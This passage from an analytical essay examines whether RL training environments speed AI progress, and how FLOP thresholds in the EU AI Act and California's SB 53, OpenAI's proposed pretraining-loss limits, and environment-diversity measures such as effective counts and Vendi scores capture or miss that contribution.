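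Greenblatt considered several reasons why environments might still cause a jump, including that companies might have only just started to take them seriously, so the trend wouldn't yet include most of their value. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would come from other work that was nearly as useful. Environments would have to be a far better investment than the alternatives to push progress above the trend, and little public evidence supported that. This reply depends on companies already dividing their resources fairly well. If they had badly neglected environments, correcting the mistake could have brought an unusually large gain.

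Another possibility was that models would soon be able to build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expected their help to grow gradually. Building a new class of good environments with little human help might require a model that could complete 24-hour jobs at least 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that such a model was about three years away. Automated pipelines such as CodeGym don't directly test that guess, because they start from existing problems.

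Greenblatt also doubted that fixing mistakes in large training runs would make much difference. Even a fix as useful as quadrupling compute would equal only about half a year of progress. OpenAI's advance in checking mathematical proofs, which some people connected with its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, might add less than a quarter of a year of progress in software engineering.

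These replies are less convincing together than separately, because several modest boosts could arrive in the same year and push progress above the trend. But similar boosts have presumably coincided in many earlier years, and the trend already reflects them.

### The acceleration of 2024

Reinforcement learning may have already pushed AI progress above its earlier trend once. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Greenblatt accepted that these developments had probably made progress somewhat faster than the trend, but didn't consider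 this a massive break.

However, companies changed several things at once. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning arrived within months of models that wrote out their reasoning and used more compute to answer. Progress sped up at about that time on three of its four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on work under those restrictions. This fits the idea that models improve most at what they practise, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

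### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave Greenblatt's argument a tougher test in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

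*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

Progress at Anthropic was therefore probably well above the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the 2025 argument was about the effect of better environments, whereas METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. At 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration adds 0.9 years of normal progress per year. If AI's help accounts for 80% of that, only 0.18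 years come from everything else, including any above-trend improvement in the environments that people build.

AI assistance and better environments can also be two descriptions of the same cause. Suppose one model writes and checks a thousand environments, and the next model learns from them. The resulting gain should count towards an estimate of AI's contribution to research, but a report on the second model's training might attribute it to the environments, as Alibaba's did. Greenblatt recognised in 2025 that this loop could make progress accelerate, but didn't expect it to show up much in overall progress.

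METR may have seen evidence on this point. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the internal data it received covered reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each domain. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the full report. Readers outside Anthropic and the assessment team can't tell how much of the AI's work went into building environments.

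Other explanations would give environments a larger or smaller role. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might reflect the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

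If that is right, environments may have mattered a lot, because reinforcement learning on that scale needs many tasks. The timing fits the spending on environments that Anthropic was reportedly discussing in September 2025. It could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies, since Anthropic would be catching up with a change that others had already made. METR suggests other explanations for the gap, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's account of how it began could still be partly right.

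Computing for experiments is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If labour and compute both double, the rate of progress doubles too, and compute contributes 45% of the increase on a log scale. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Research compute is used to try out ideas, which may include new environments and training methods, and it isn't included in the FLOP count for the finished model.

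The new tests in METR's later update to its time-horizon work include tasks that require judgment as well as tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on judgment than on coding. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If graded environments drove much of recent progress, we'd expect the largest gains where grading is easy. But judgment may also lag because it is harder, or because developers have put less effort into it.

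### Human experts, know-how and AI labour

In a 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), Greenblatt still thought that environments had become much better since 2024. Greenblatt credited this mostly to developers knowing which environments to build and how to structure them, and to the huge amount of AI labour that now goes into building them, and less to hiring more human experts. Greenblatt thought that missing the last two doublings of expert-made data wouldn't have made a huge difference.

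Part of this view was already in the 2025 article, which suggested that better methods might improve environments more than higher spending would. Greenblatt's assessment of AI changed more. In 2025, Greenblatt thought models would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own, but by the time of the interview considered them pretty good at this when they had some sense of what the environment should be.

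Patel was less willing to discount human expertise and pointed to a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, which suggests that compute is the more important driver. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it.

A simple model shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose capability is proportional to compute<sup>a</sup> × data<sup>d</sup>, and a developer splits its budget optimally between the two. It will then spend on compute and data in the ratio a to d. If that ratio is 10 to 1, doubling the data raises capability as much as increasing compute by about 7% (a factor of 2<sup>1/10</sup>), and doubling it twice is equivalent to about 15% more compute. This supports Greenblatt's claim about missing the last two doublings. But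 with no data, the formula gives zero capability, as in Patel's comparison with oil.

The model also assumes that a developer can always buy more data at the same price. Patel thinks compute is easier to scale up, and if good environments are scarce, another one could be worth much more than environments' share of spending suggests. That share also leaves out much of what Greenblatt considers important, because budgets count the models that build environments as compute and the researchers who know what to build as salaries. A developer could therefore owe a large part of its progress to environments while spending little on outside data.

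Greenblatt suggested comparing two ways of post-training a model. In one, Claude Mythos 5 would design the process with today's methods, material from the internet and very little help from human experts. In the other, it would have only the methods of 2024 but a great deal of expert help. Greenblatt expected the version with modern methods to do quite well, but acknowledged that the model to train would need to be chosen carefully, since Mythos 5 might not be able to produce a model more capable than itself. The comparison would help show how much human expertise still matters, but it wouldn't measure the total contribution of environments, because both models could train in them.

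## What FLOP counts and pretraining loss leave out

The number of operations used to train a model doesn't show whether it practised in ten environments or ten thousand. This matters because laws in Europe and California already use operation counts to decide which models to regulate. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a basis for shared limits on AI development, doesn't show how many environments a model practised in either.

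### The ledger of one training run

The worked example in the first section had 10,000 tasks, 64 rollouts per task and a model with 17 billion active parameters. The rollouts and weight updates took 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. A complete account of the run needs at least five more items.

To estimate them roughly, suppose a second model of the same size reads every rollout once to grade it. The developer tests 80,000 candidate tasks to find 10,000 useful ones, as in the earlier example, and abandons three trial runs, each a quarter the size of the final one. People write the tasks at $500 each.

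| Line | Amount in the example | Part of the usual FLOP total? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Yes |
| Weight updates | 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Yes |
| Model-based grader | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Rarely |
| Environment servers | Processor time, not usually given in FLOP | No |
| Testing candidate tasks | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Rarely |
| Abandoned runs | 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | No |
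| Human labour | $5 million | No |

The compute adds up to nearly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than twice the usual total, so two people could honestly report figures for the same run that differ by a factor of two. The grader's compute depends heavily on how much it reads. If it read only a final answer of 1,000 tokens instead of the whole rollout, it would use about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, one-fiftieth as much.

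Compute spent on abandoned runs is the hardest part for an outsider to reconstruct. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, attempted a similar reconstruction for pretraining, cataloguing 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. His catalogue doesn't cover the experiments that developers run to find good environments.

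Even a ledger with every line filled in would, like the short formula, say little about the variety of the tasks.

### What the legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the recitals, which explain the law's intent, this total includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

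California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.

| Line | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes |
| Weight updates | Yes | Yes |
| Model-based grader | Probably | Probably |
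| Environment servers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Writing and testing tasks with a model | Probably | Unclear |
| Abandoned runs | Probably not | Probably not |
| Human labour | No | No |

Neither law mentions graders or environment servers, so the less certain entries are interpretations of general wording. The servers run software such as databases and web browsers, which mostly do integer arithmetic. The EU's unit excludes integer operations. SB 53's includes them, but it isn't obvious that a model was "trained using" the computer that ran its practice website.

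Both laws therefore count reinforcement learning, and a developer can't avoid them by moving compute out of pretraining. But they don't measure how much the model learned from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that pretraining and reasoning training turn compute into capability at different rates, yet an operation counts the same in either. Caputo (2025) raised a related concern in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws then being written mostly assumed larger pretraining runs would lead to more advanced AI.

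The measurements are also coarse. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a provider estimate its total from its hardware (chips, running time, peak speed and utilisation) or from the size of the model and its training data, and they accept an error of up to 30%. At the threshold, that is 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough for about 700 runs like the one in the ledger or five times the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1. A developer could therefore train on a new collection of environments and add less compute than the margin of error.

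The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The criteria it must consider include the quality or size of the training data and how well the model learns new tasks. An official could argue that a large, varied supply of environments falls under the training data criterion. California has no equivalent, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

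### Frontier models below 10<sup>26</sup>

On 4 December, Anthropic released figures on its own training that made the California threshold look less reliable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper behind the standard FLOP formula, added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

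The figure apparently covers post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed this on X. The figure would mean much less if it covered only pretraining. It is still unclear whether it also includes graders, or the models that write and test environments.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53. But some of its duties, such as publishing a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, wouldn't apply to models below the compute threshold, however capable.

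Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he uses "algorithmic progress" as broadly as Epoch AI does, the term includes better data and environments. His statement is good evidence that training compute explains less of the progress than many people assumed, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much of the rest came from environments.

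### Pacing development by loss

OpenAI's proposal starts from a different measure. Pretraining loss is the average surprise of a pretrained model at text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens was about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means it was about 50%.

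Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. If he is right, surprising new capabilities mainly come from better prediction, so a measure of prediction should give warning of them even when nobody knows which tests to run. This measure would also work no matter how much of the research AI was doing.

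He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full.

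OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own unpublished code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A FLOP count alone wouldn't have explained this change, since better training methods also lower the loss. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

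The flat part of the curve matters more for environments. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that its progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Someone tracking only the loss would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress.

### Kaplan's objections

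The basic problem is that a developer measures loss before reinforcement learning begins. Whatever the model later learns from its environments can't change the figure. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
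|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by about 0.002, roughly a month's progress at the 2022–25 rate, while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was more than a year of progress ahead of o3 on loss but 12 points behind it on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a milder version of this pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

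*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. This seems right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of environments. OpenAI used more reinforcement-learning compute for o3 than for o1, probably on more tasks, and both reasoning models also use more compute per answer than GPT-4o.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number through their choice of training setup or test format. The way a model divides text into tokens has a similar effect. Suppose a model's total loss over a passage is 90. If its tokeniser splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. With 130 tokens, it is 0.69, inside the window where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, although the model predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per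 word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead would mostly fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment wasn't hard. For now, each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones, someone skilled might have to read the training code and data.

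Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who can't lower the loss will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Building environments would then be one of the most attractive ways to keep improving a model without crossing the limit.

It is uncertain how much capability reinforcement learning could add under a cap on pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. But Khatri and colleagues found that larger models have a higher performance ceiling in reinforcement learning. If that also holds for better-pretrained models at the frontier, a cap on loss would eventually limit how much capability any set of environments could add.

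Pachocki anticipated part of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, he names advances outside pretraining as one of four weaknesses in the idea, and his proposal refers to "other measurements" as well as perplexity. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit because an incomplete rule can be a first step towards a better one. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and apply them all at once when it ended.

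Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. A capability index would at least show a jump caused by new environments, but only after the developer had trained the model, and it wouldn't identify the cause.

### What disclosure would reveal

Under the other 2026 proposals, companies would report on their activities as well as their models. Anthropic's three measures of development pace, published in September, would reveal environment growth only indirectly. If Claude wrote thousands of new environments, the share of research done by AI might rise, but it might rise just as much if Claude spent the time improving chip code. Compute allocation has the same problem. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its internal risk assessment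 teams is more promising, because the evaluators could ask directly how the training tasks had changed.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a plan that would create much better records. A company would log every workload on its chips, measured in GPU-hours, and for research jobs it would also log the code and datasets. One entry in the paper's sample log uses a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". An auditor who saw "rl-envs-v3" in the next period would know that the collection had changed and could ask to inspect it.

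The public would learn far less. About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its compute that went to each broad purpose, such as 64% for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Because generating and filtering training data counts as capabilities research, the company could double the share it uses to make environments from 2% to 4%, take the difference from other capabilities research and still report 64%. It would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, but only from research it classifies as not advancing capabilities.

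Environments from outside suppliers would be harder to detect, because the suppliers may have used their own computers. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most and want companies to state explicitly that they aren't using it. Work done by people is even harder to detect. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that need little computing as negligible. An accountant who spends a month writing expense-report tasks uses almost no compute, so her work isn't counted.

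That choice makes sense for their purpose, which is to slow progress by restricting compute. New tasks improve a model only once the developer trains on them, and that training counts toward the FLOP total. The choice makes less sense for anyone who wants to know why a new model is better than expected.

### A larger step on the same compute

Suppose a developer trains two models from the same pretrained base, using the run in the ledger for both. The first model practises on an old set of 10,000 tasks and still gets a mixture of passes and failures on 12% of them, about the share that Lu and colleagues found in public mathematics collections. The second practises on a broad new set and gets a mixture on 60%.

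| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Groups with a training signal, at the start | 1,200 | 6,000 |

The second model gets five times as many useful comparisons, drawn from more varied work. The controlled experiments suggest that it would be more capable, perhaps by a lot if the first had nearly stopped improving. Neither FLOP counts nor pretraining loss would show a noticeable increase in scale. If the training program dropped groups with identical scores, the first run would do far fewer weight updates. At the starting shares, the totals would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the first run and 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the second. That difference is only about 0.2% of the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to pretrain a model of this size in the first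 section's example. An outsider also couldn't tell whether it came from better tasks or from more rollouts.

The three Sonnet models are the closest public case, since their index rose ten points while their loss hardly changed. Anthropic hasn't said how much reinforcement-learning compute each one used, so it's unclear whether they match the rest of the example.

An agreement to keep steps small could fail in the same way. Developers might promise to train each new model with at most twice as much compute as the last. If better environments improve the model as much as tripling the compute would, and the two gains multiply, a developer could keep this promise and still take a step equivalent to using six times the compute.

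A developer also has some control over the total that regulators see. SB 53 counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning toward the total for the modified model. That total grows slowly if a company keeps training its previous model on each new set of tasks, but stays about the same from release to release if it starts from the original base model every time.

### Why compute still counts

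Compute is still useful to regulators. A developer can calculate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the planned running time. The AI Act relies on this when it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Loss can be measured only once pretraining is under way, and nobody knows how much capability a new set of environments has added until the reinforcement learning is well advanced. Compute is also easier to check, because chips and data centres are hard to hide. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep errors in a company's compute accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried to mislead the auditors.

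Compute also limits how much practice a model can get, however many environments exist. With the formula and assumptions from the first section, the largest number of tasks a run can cover is:

tasks = C / (8N × tokens per rollout × rollouts per task)

With the recorded 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the run can cover 10,000 tasks at 64 rollouts each, or 80,000 at eight. Giving that developer a million tasks wouldn't help much, because the compute is only enough for 640,000 rollouts, fewer than one per task.

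At the legal thresholds, though, the limit is very loose. If training the same model used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning alone, the model could attempt 23 million tasks 64 times each, over 60 times the number of tasks in Prime Intellect's large open collection. With longer rollouts of a million tokens, the number falls to slightly over a million tasks, which is within the range that a billion dollars might buy.

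The more serious difficulty is that the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. backslashN sees Anthropic's figure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov replies that some minimum remains. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and methods discovered since have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and better environments would lower the minimum further.

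*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a more modest use of compute, as a first filter. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and proposes using thresholds to pick out models for closer examination, with regulators updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time. Such a filter can be useful despite many errors, as long as it catches the most capable models. By Anthropic's figures, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP already misses some of them. Lowering it to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> would catch more, but also a growing number of models that are nowhere near the frontier.

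## Ways to measure the environments behind a model

He, Chen and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens and operations, and one finished 14 percentage points ahead. The runs differed in how they divided their data between tasks, environments and repeated rollouts, and in how much feedback the graders gave. A good measure of environment supply would distinguish these runs, ideally before training had finished. Developers could record several numbers that might do this, but each can mislead when used alone.

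### Environments, tasks and copies

The simplest measure is a count, but one collection can have several. These are the counts for the software-repair environments that He and colleagues used:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Bug reports | About 2,400 |
| Environments the generator produced | 1,024 |
| Distinct environments | 128 |
| Code repositories | 11 |

Under one definition, two environments are the same if their tools, the structure of their stored data, their responses to actions and their form of grading all match. A new bug report in an unchanged repository is therefore a new task in the same environment. A different program for running the tests makes a new environment, because the agent has to read its results in a new format. By this definition, seven out of eight environments from one generator were duplicates.

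Even a count of distinct environments can miss how much they differ from one another. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained each model on 64 environments, keeping compute and the number of tasks fixed. A model trained on 64 versions of one repository solved 18.0% of problems in unfamiliar repositories, while one trained on eight versions of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. Counting repositories would have distinguished the two training sets, but puzzles and office software have no equally obvious unit to count.

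Counts of tasks have a similar problem. Three volunteers judged whether the two tasks in each of 500 pairs needed different skills or ways of using tools. Treating all tasks as distinct, as a raw count does, matched the majority's judgment for only 68% of the pairs. Comparing the tasks' wording raised this to 80%, and comparing the sequences of tools in a sample solution raised it to 87%. An auditor with sample solutions could therefore improve on a raw count with little effort.

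Some large environment counts refer to copies running at the same time. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator that generates its own levels. Their algorithm repeatedly collects experience from all the copies and then updates the agent. Agents stopped improving within 10 billion steps with the usual 2,048 copies, but kept improving up to a trillion steps with about a million copies spread over 128 chips.

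The extra copies helped mainly by giving each update more experience, which made it less noisy. Beukman and colleagues point out that a developer could get exactly the same effect with fewer copies by storing experience until there was enough for a large update. The figure of a million copies therefore describes the size of a batch more than the variety of the training. Batch size and variety are hard to separate in Kinetix, because nearly every copy ran a different level. But larger batches also made agents less likely to stop improving on a fixed set of 512 simulated robot bodies, where the variety stayed the same.

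Alibaba Cloud uses a similar number in its announcement of Qwen3.5, which says the training system can handle "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments". This figure describes the system's capacity. The announcement doesn't give the number of distinct environments or tasks, and a million containers could each hold a different application or all hold copies of the same one.

The amount of code in an environment is another possible measure. Zhang and colleagues treat it as only a rough sign of engineering effort, because it depends heavily on the programming language and how much existing software the builder reuses. They prefer measures based on behaviour, such as the length of the shortest solution, the number of useful actions at each step and the delay before feedback arrives. These describe difficulty rather than variety, but they would at least distinguish 10,000 one-step tasks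 from 10,000 tasks that take 50 steps.

### Money and expert hours

Spending and expert hours are easier to verify than most other measures because an auditor can check invoices and payrolls. They could be good indicators while people do most of the work at stable prices. But a developer might pay several times as much for exclusive rights to the same environment, and automation has made some kinds of task extremely cheap to produce.

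$1 million buys 2,000 tasks from human experts at $500 each. He and colleagues generated tasks for about $0.18 each, so the same money would buy 5.6 million. They generated environments for about $4 each, compared with $20,000 for a typical copy of a website. Because these products are very different, total spending is a poor measure of what a developer has.

He and colleagues also estimated how much generated material is worth compared with real material. When half of the environments were generated, each generated one was worth up to 0.71 of a real one, depending on the method. For generated tasks, the figure was between 0.51 and 0.57. The value fell as the generated share grew. With about nine generated environments for every real one, or about three generated tasks for every real task, the model did 5% worse than with real material alone. Spending on generated tasks therefore can't be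 converted into an equivalent number of real tasks at a fixed rate.

The comparison between *RLVE* and DeepMath-103K also shows that cost can be a poor guide to quality. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, according to *RLVE*, but the model trained on it scored about two points lower than the one trained on *RLVE*'s handmade puzzles. Zeng and colleagues describe their puzzle suite as much cheaper, though the comparison leaves out the cost of their own labour.

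Recording expert hours would fill that gap, but an hour spent removing bad tasks counts the same as an hour spent designing good ones. If models take over writing and checking environments, hours can also fall while the supply of environments grows. Spending and hours are probably most useful for comparing one developer's consecutive models over a short period, and only if the record includes the compute used to build environments.

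### The effective number of environments

A diversity index adjusts a count for how evenly a developer uses its environments. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of tasks that belong to environment i, the effective number of environments is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

N<sub>eff</sub> = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

If ten environments each hold 10% of the tasks, the effective number is 10. If one holds 91% and the other nine hold 1% each, the calculation is:

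- Large environment: −0.91 × ln 0.91 ≈ 0.086
- Nine small ones: −9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.414
- Effective number: exp(0.086 + 0.414) ≈ 1.65

The second collection has ten environments but offers little more variety than one. The exact figure depends on the index. Another common one, 1 / Σ p<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>, gives small shares less weight and yields an effective number of 1.21.

An index based on tasks can also fall when a collection improves. Suppose a developer has ten environments with 100 tasks each and adds 9,000 good tasks to one of them. The effective number drops from 10 to 1.65, although the developer has lost nothing. Training depends on how often the model practises in each environment. *RLVE* chooses an environment at random for each new problem, so the model would practise equally in all ten, however many tasks each contained. Shares of rollouts are therefore a better basis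 for the index than shares of tasks.

He and colleagues tested whether an effective number would change their results. With a plain count of distinct environments, each doubling removed about 25% of the loss that more environments could remove. When they used an entropy-based effective number instead, each doubling removed about 23%. The adjustment made little difference because they had already removed the duplicates, but it would matter much more in a lopsided collection.

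### Allowing for similarity

The effective number still treats ten nearly identical online shops as ten environments. The Vendi score corrects for this by using the similarity of every pair, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The similarities form a square table, or matrix, which is divided by the number of environments, n. If λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>n</sub> are the eigenvalues of the result (numbers that describe how much variation lies in each independent direction), the score is

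Vendi = exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>)

Ten completely different environments score 10, and ten identical ones score 1. Two environments score 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5 and 1.22 if it is 0.9.

Deciding what makes environments similar is difficult. A program that compares text would rate two shops as different if they sell different products, even if they have the same buttons and an agent may use them in the same way. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which applies the score to generated text, warns that the score depends on the similarity measure and compares only scores that use the same one. *VendiRL* (2025) found that agents rewarded for diversity learned different behaviours when the similarity measure changed. It also notes that comparing collections assumes they have similar numbers of items.

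*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes several simpler methods, such as removing environments with similar descriptions and recording which kinds of tools a collection covers. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared the descriptions, databases and tools of 1,000 generated environments. Its diversity measure stayed stable as the collection grew, which the paper takes as a sign that new environments weren't duplicates. But if the measure is an average distance between pairs, copying every environment once would hardly change it, so the paper's separate search for duplicated code is an important check.

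Greater diversity doesn't guarantee a better model, either. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) calculated Vendi scores for sets of worked solutions that used between 1 and 64 problem-solving strategies. The best models tended to come from more diverse sets, but performance didn't rise with every increase in the score. These were solutions rather than environments, so the result is only suggestive.

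Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that increasing the number of visual environment types up to 200 while keeping compute fixed sometimes lowered performance. One model trained on a mixture scored 10.7% lower than the average of models trained separately on each environment. When the same environments were described in text, the difference was only 1.3%. The benefit of variety in the text-based *RLVE* puzzles may therefore not extend to agents that work from images.

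Zhu and colleagues propose measuring diversity by the abilities that agents need. They collected 40 rollouts from each environment and had GPT-5 divide them into small steps, such as identifying a target's position, which produced a list of 72 core abilities. Training on 30 environments chosen to cover the whole list could give better results than training on all 200. The method is promising, but the selection also avoided environments whose weight updates pulled the model in opposite directions, so broad coverage may not explain the whole gain. The method also relies on GPT-5 to decide what counts as an ability.

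### The share of tasks that give a signal

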